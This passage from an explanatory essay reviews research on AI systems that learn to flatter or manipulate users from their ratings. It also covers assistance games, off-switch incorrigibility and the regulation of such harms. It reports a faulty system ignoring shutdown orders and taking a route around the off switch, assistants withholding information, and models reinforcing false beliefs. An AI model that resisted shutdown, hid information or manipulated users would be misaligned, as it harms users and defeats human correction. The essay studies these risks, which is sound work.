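Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate over roughly a year. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had actually adopted a false belief. But conversations in which users had acted against their own values were rated well below average.

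Relying on user ratings may therefore reduce the harms that people notice and reinforce the ones they don't. The finding about regretted actions follows partly from the method, which used regret as one sign of such actions. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, since a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy will naturally be grateful for help uncovering it.

Even so, high ratings don't guarantee that training will make a model worse. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. This one had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing from more answers neither increased nor reduced the share of such replies by much. A reward that includes other goals can apparently offset the effect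 of user approval. This fits OpenAI's explanation that its main reward had been restraining GPT-4o until the update weakened that reward's influence.

### The people who receive the messages

In Story 3a, much of the damage falls on people like Julia, who receive the helper's messages. The best experiment on recipients is more encouraging. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied "smart replies", the short suggested answers that made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail in 2017. They paired strangers to discuss a policy issue by text and randomly gave some of them access to Google's suggestions. Because access was random and invisible to the partner, the researchers could separate the effect of the suggestions from the effect of the kind of person who likes to use them.

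The more smart replies people sent, the more cooperative their partners found them and the closer their partners felt to them. But partners who *suspected* someone of using smart replies rated that person as less cooperative and felt less close to them. Partners were poor at guessing, as suspected use correlated only weakly with actual use. The result about suspicion is only a correlation, so people who came across as cold may have attracted the suspicion.

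These findings count against the idea that AI-written messages inevitably make people distrust each other. They count less against Story 3a itself, because smart replies are a different product. The replies were brief, tended to be cheerful, and came without a private note about how the other person might take offence. The participants were also strangers who talked for about seven minutes, so they had no existing relationship to damage. Hohenstein and colleagues say the long-term effects are unknown.

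In their second experiment, with 291 pairs, the researchers replaced Google's suggestions with negative ones, and the conversations became more negative. The words people typed on their own hardly changed, so almost all of the difference came from the suggested messages. This is some evidence that a company can shift the tone of many conversations by changing its suggestions, but it doesn't show that people go on to adopt the tone as their own, as they do in the story.

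Suspicion could matter more as AI writing spreads. If people begin to assume that any considerate message came from a machine, they may trust considerate messages less, even when a person wrote them. This loss of trust would resemble the one in Story 3a, but it would have a different cause, and a better reward for the helper wouldn't prevent it.

### Mediators between governments

There is much less evidence for Story 3b, in which governments come to depend on software that negotiates their treaties. Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, reports that diplomats already use AI to draft speeches and bilateral agreements, study their counterparts and test their arguments before a negotiation. Britain's Foreign Office has a tool that drafts replies to routine consular emails for officials to approve or edit.

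Each of these tools works for one government, and officials decide what to do with the output, whereas the corrupt mediator in the story mediates between the parties and learns from how much they all use it. Slunkin expects people to stay involved in most such decisions over the next five years and thinks negotiation will probably be the hardest part of diplomacy to automate. The discussion of negotiation covers current uses and forecasts, but doesn't measure whether agreements have become more complex or officials less able to manage without the software, so it can't confirm the story or count against it.

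There is slightly more evidence about the learning process. The toy experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggested that ordinary training seldom produces tactics that take as long to work as the mediator's. Williams and colleagues tried training their chatbot over conversations of up to ten steps, expecting manipulation to get worse. Instead, training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two steps. They blame their training method and expect better ones to make manipulation more effective. So far, models have been shown to learn short-term flattery, but not a slow campaign to make a client dependent.

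### What these studies leave unobserved

None of these studies shows a model learning to frighten its users to get better ratings. Rewards from real people mostly pushed models towards warmth and agreement, which would tend to make a user too confident about Julia instead of too nervous. The closest example to the email helper's anxious notes is the simulated booking assistant that raised doubts about the weather, and it did so to avoid a complaint. Critch and Russell's general point about proxies doesn't depend on which emotion the software exploits, but the particular harm in their story depends on users becoming anxious.

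Racketeering, in which a system gains use by creating problems, is also missing from the evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that people became less willing to settle a conflict and more willing to consult the chatbot again. Together these effects could produce racketeering, since a longer quarrel gives people more occasions to ask for advice. But the study measured only people's intentions on a single day. It would have needed to follow the same people for months to see whether their quarrels lasted and they consulted the chatbot more often.

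The largest gap in the evidence is about lasting harm across a society. A 10% drop in willingness to apologise could do a great deal of harm if hundreds of millions of people asked chatbots about their quarrels, or it could fade by the next morning. The existing studies can't show which is more likely. They also don't track whether the harm spreads from users to everyone else, which is how a bad product becomes a societal problem in Story 3a. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the software across whole workplaces or towns and track how people there write to one another, including those who never use it.

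## What safeguards do Critch and Russell propose, and would they work?

The easiest safeguard that Critch and Russell discuss is to ask people how they are faring, separately from counting how much they use the product. The makers of the email helper wish they had tried this. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published studies of this kind.

### Asking users how they are

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) searched over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a 28-day randomised trial with close to 1,000 people. The effects of talking to ChatGPT by voice varied with how people felt at the start and how long they used it in total. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues, so an average over all users could hide them. OpenAI reported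 that long daily use was correlated with worse outcomes, but warned that this didn't show that the use caused them. People who are already unhappy may use ChatGPT more.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that their well-being was more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. According to a Chinese-language summary, Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again half a year later, measuring their life satisfaction, sense of capability, view of themselves and relationships. Only the sense of capability changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 overall and by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. A quarter of that age group reported losing skills, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

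Usage figures would not have shown any of this, which supports the remedy in Story 3a. But Anthropic had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, so the fall could have other causes. Also, fewer than a third of the original respondents took part in the second survey.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did have a comparison group. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI. The statistical evidence on loneliness is moderate (p = 0.03 at the end of the break), but participants gave a believable explanation. They said they had asked other people for help with tasks they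 would otherwise have given to AI.

A satisfaction survey would probably miss an effect like this. Most of the participants used AI mainly to get work done, and someone can be delighted with the work without noticing the conversations they no longer have. Anthropic found no significant change in its users' relationships over six months, but that doesn't contradict the experiment, because people who had already stopped asking their colleagues for help before March would show no further change.

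Surveys also miss whatever their designers didn't think to ask about, but open-ended interviews can help with that. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for example, a lawyer who saves time by having AI review contracts worries about losing the ability to read without its help.

How a company uses the answers also matters. If it trains the helper to raise users' reported mood, the survey becomes another proxy, and flattery is an easy way to raise the scores. The survey is more useful as an independent check that can block a release. Companies may also favor figures that are much easier to collect. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports from aggregated data that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, but learning whether they are better off takes a separate study.

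### A helper that is unsure what its user wants

Measuring well-being doesn't change what the software optimises. To change that, Critch and Russell suggest an assistance game, a model in which an AI system serves a person's preferences but has to learn what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives a formal definition.

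The game has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on the state of the world, on what both players do, and on a parameter θ (theta) that represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each value θ might have. At each step both players act and see what the other did, and the robot revises its probabilities. Because they share a reward that depends on the true θ, the robot does better by learning θ and the human does better by teaching it, so nobody has to program either behaviour.

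In their example of teaching, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot that has been watching then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that inferred a general liking for paperclips would then make 90 of them, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The person does better to make one of each, giving up 0.04 to show the robot that they value the two almost equally.

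Uncertainty about what a user wants can also make it worthwhile to ask, as in this simplified, invented example of an email helper. Sending a message is worth +2 if the user wants it sent and −4 if they don't, and interrupting them to ask is worth −0.5. If the helper asks, it sends the message only when the answer is yes.

| Helper's expected score | If it is 50% sure the user wants the message sent | If it is 95% sure |
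|---|---|---|
| Send at once | −1 | 1.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.5 | 1.4 |

At 50%, sending scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, while asking scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the helper asks. With these figures, asking is the best choice whenever the helper's probability is between 25% and 87.5%. A helper rewarded for every message sent would have no such reason to ask, because asking could only stop a message from being sent.

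Critch and Russell argue that deception and racketeering are poor strategies in an assistance game. If the helper frightens the user into pressing "send", the click no longer shows whether the user wanted the message sent, so the helper loses evidence about θ. If the helper creates a problem in order to solve it, the user is worse off, which lowers the helper's score. The same reasoning applies to a helper that stops its user from turning it off. Critch and Russell claim only that the approach helps "to some degree".

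Later work shows why that caution was sensible. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) proved that an assistant with exactly its user's goals can still have reasons to withhold information. If people make more mistakes when they have more to consider, the assistant may hide some of the facts to make the decision easier. It may also hide information to learn the user's preferences from what they choose without it, though this reason disappears if the user can tell the assistant what they want. Finally, it may suppress one piece of information as a signal about another that only it has.

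Emmons and colleagues call this interference instead of deception, because a user who knows how the assistant behaves can still form accurate beliefs. But few users of a commercial product would know how it behaves. To users, an email helper that hid a friend's angry message for their own good would look much like one that hid it to protect its ratings.

### When the helper is wrong about people

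Critch and Russell admit two limits to assistance games, one of which is that the game can have the wrong parameters. In the table, a helper that is 95% sure sends the message without asking. If users actually want only half of such messages sent, they lose an average of 1 unit per message, whereas asking would have gained them 0.5. The helper still has the right objective, but its bad estimate gives it no reason to ask.

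*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs a similar failure in a game with an off switch. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the system's model of human preferences. The faulty system ignores orders to shut down, and half the time the human loses 50 units as a result, an average loss of 2.5 units over all games. Since the human can never gain more than 2 units, the game has a negative expected value for them whatever orders they give.

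Forcing the system to obey the shutdown order solved the problem until Carey added a route that avoided the switch. The faulty system then took that route. People install an off switch in case everything else fails, but the assistance game guarantees obedience only if the system's model of the reward is correct.

The system can also misread behaviour. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared systems that assume people are teaching them with systems that assume people are just doing the task. They proved that, in any game where both players share the same payoff, mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching does no better than mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour, and can do worse. In data from 60 people moving around a simple grid, the system that assumed people were just doing the task guessed their goals slightly better even when they were trying to teach, although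 the difference was not statistically significant. If someone late for a train sends a draft without reading it, a helper that treats the click as a lesson would wrongly conclude that they approve of the draft's tone.

More data won't necessarily correct this. Milli and Dragan found that a model that predicts people's actions more accurately can be worse at inferring what they want. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) suggests the problem is more general. It proves that a very wide range of models for inferring preferences from behaviour are, in principle, highly sensitive to tiny errors in assumptions about how much people discount the future or how actions affect the world. Both kinds of error matter for the email helper because its users get relief today and distrust years later.

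The other limit is that the system may change the preferences it is supposed to serve. The 2016 definition keeps those preferences, θ, fixed throughout the game, but in Story 3a they change. After a few years of alarming notes, users come to want guarded replies, and a helper that supplies them is correctly serving their current preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would initially rate his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once converted he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step, converting him yields a net gain by the third step. Judging every step by his original preferences avoids this, but it would reward the system for keeping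 Bob a conspiracy theorist if he had started out as one.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was so cautious that it often favoured doing nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. As a modest first step, an email company could record what users want when they start and investigate if that changes a lot.

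### Can anyone build one?

When Critch and Russell wrote, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which house they had in mind. There were more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Human players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert scored 1.7, and the expert scored 4.0. The AssistanceZero assistant often learned to remove similar blocks after a player broke a misplaced one.

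A standard reinforcement learning method had failed at the same task. The researchers tried to improve it by rewarding the assistant only for its own building, but noted that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building so it could do the work itself. That behavior would be close to racketeering, and it would have resulted from a small change meant to speed up learning. Laidlaw and colleagues left language models for future work.

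*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Much as in the table above, the model lists what the user might mean, weights each possibility, predicts the likely answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On household planning tasks, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. However, the users were simulated, and the weights come from a language model's own judgement, so the problem of false confidence remains.

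Ordinary models don't reliably behave this way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that standard reasoning agents asked fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of turns when given written instructions about which piece to place, but the later GPT-5.5 did so in only 8.8%.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that, in one version of the game that players repeat many times, no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63% of the best achievable reward, unless a widely held belief about computation is false. An email helper could be useful well short of that, so the lack of reliable models of people seems a more serious obstacle than this mathematical limit.

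### Serving more than one person

All of this concerns one person relying on one system, which Critch and Russell call single/single delegation. But an email also affects people other than its sender. Julia would like an honest answer, the company wants people to use its product, and the public benefits if people can trust what they read. Critch and Russell call it multi/single delegation when one helper has to serve them all, and multi/multi delegation when many people rely on many systems, as when Julia replies using a helper of her own.

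It is difficult to fix the multi/single case by adding everyone's preferences to the helper's objective. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) explains that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, and that people may gain by misrepresenting what they want. If the helper weighed the sender's wish for discretion against Julia's wish for candour, both people would have a reason to exaggerate. The paper studies a game in which people reveal their preferences through choices that affect their own payoff, so lying lowers that payoff. But Julia doesn't use the sender's helper, so she makes no choices from which it could learn.

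The multi/multi case can go wrong even if every helper serves its own user perfectly. In the milder invented figures from earlier, guarded emails were worth 65 to their sender instead of 60 but did 14 units of harm to the recipient. If the user and Julia write to each other, their totals are as follows, with the user's first.

| | Julia's helper writes plainly | Julia's helper writes guardedly |
|---|---|---|
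| User's helper writes plainly | 60, 60 | 46, 65 |
| User's helper writes guardedly | 65, 46 | 51, 51 |

Each helper gains 5 units for its own user by being guarded, whatever the other helper does. When both are guarded, each user ends up with 51 units instead of 60. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and better knowledge of either user's preferences would only make the helpers reach this outcome more reliably. Critch and Russell warn about such dilemmas and write that a good theory of multi/multi delegation will be necessary, but they don't offer one.

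### Law and inspection

One way out of such a dilemma is a rule that binds every helper. Under Type 3, Critch and Russell mention laws against false advertising and racketeering as historical examples of how societies have balanced free speech against widespread deception and manipulation. Neither kind of law fits Julia's case closely. False-advertising law mostly concerns sellers' claims about their products, but the helper's misleading notes are about Julia. Racketeering law targets deliberate crimes, and nobody at the email company intends one.

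Their proposals under Type 4, wilful indifference, fit better. They suggest that technology companies with many users could be expected to keep accounts of how they affect their users' well-being, and that society should continually examine companies that deploy interactive algorithms, as it does food and drug companies. They also want AI systems that outside auditors can understand. Elsewhere they give a good reason for the comparison with food. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health without being noticeable in any one meal, so consumers can't protect themselves and regulators have to test for it.

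Such a duty would suit Type 3 because it wouldn't depend on a company suspecting harm. The makers of the email helper saw no danger, so a rule that applied only to products their makers considered risky would not have covered it. But testing for this kind of harm would be harder than measuring lead in a sample of food. To detect the anxiety an email helper will cause in five years, inspectors would need long studies of people, including people who don't use the product. At least some of that work doesn't require access to the software's inner workings, which defeated the auditor in Story 4. For example, Zhao and colleagues learned something important about ChatGPT by having people stop using it.

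Current rules require little of this. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these describe how the companies plan to manage risks as they build more capable models. They could easily leave out the email helper, whose harm comes from how many people use it.

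European Union law comes closer, with a requirement very similar to what Critch and Russell proposed. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess serious risks to people's mental well-being and pay for an independent audit every year. But the Act's definition of an online platform leaves out email and private messaging, so it probably wouldn't cover the helper.

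The EU's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, and its preamble recognises that such harm can build up over time. The ban can apply even if the provider didn't intend the harm, which makes it relevant to Type 3. However, a regulator would have to show that the notes were "purposefully manipulative", even though nobody designed them to frighten people, and that they caused the population's anxiety. If the company never had to measure its users' anxiety, outside researchers would have to provide much of that evidence.
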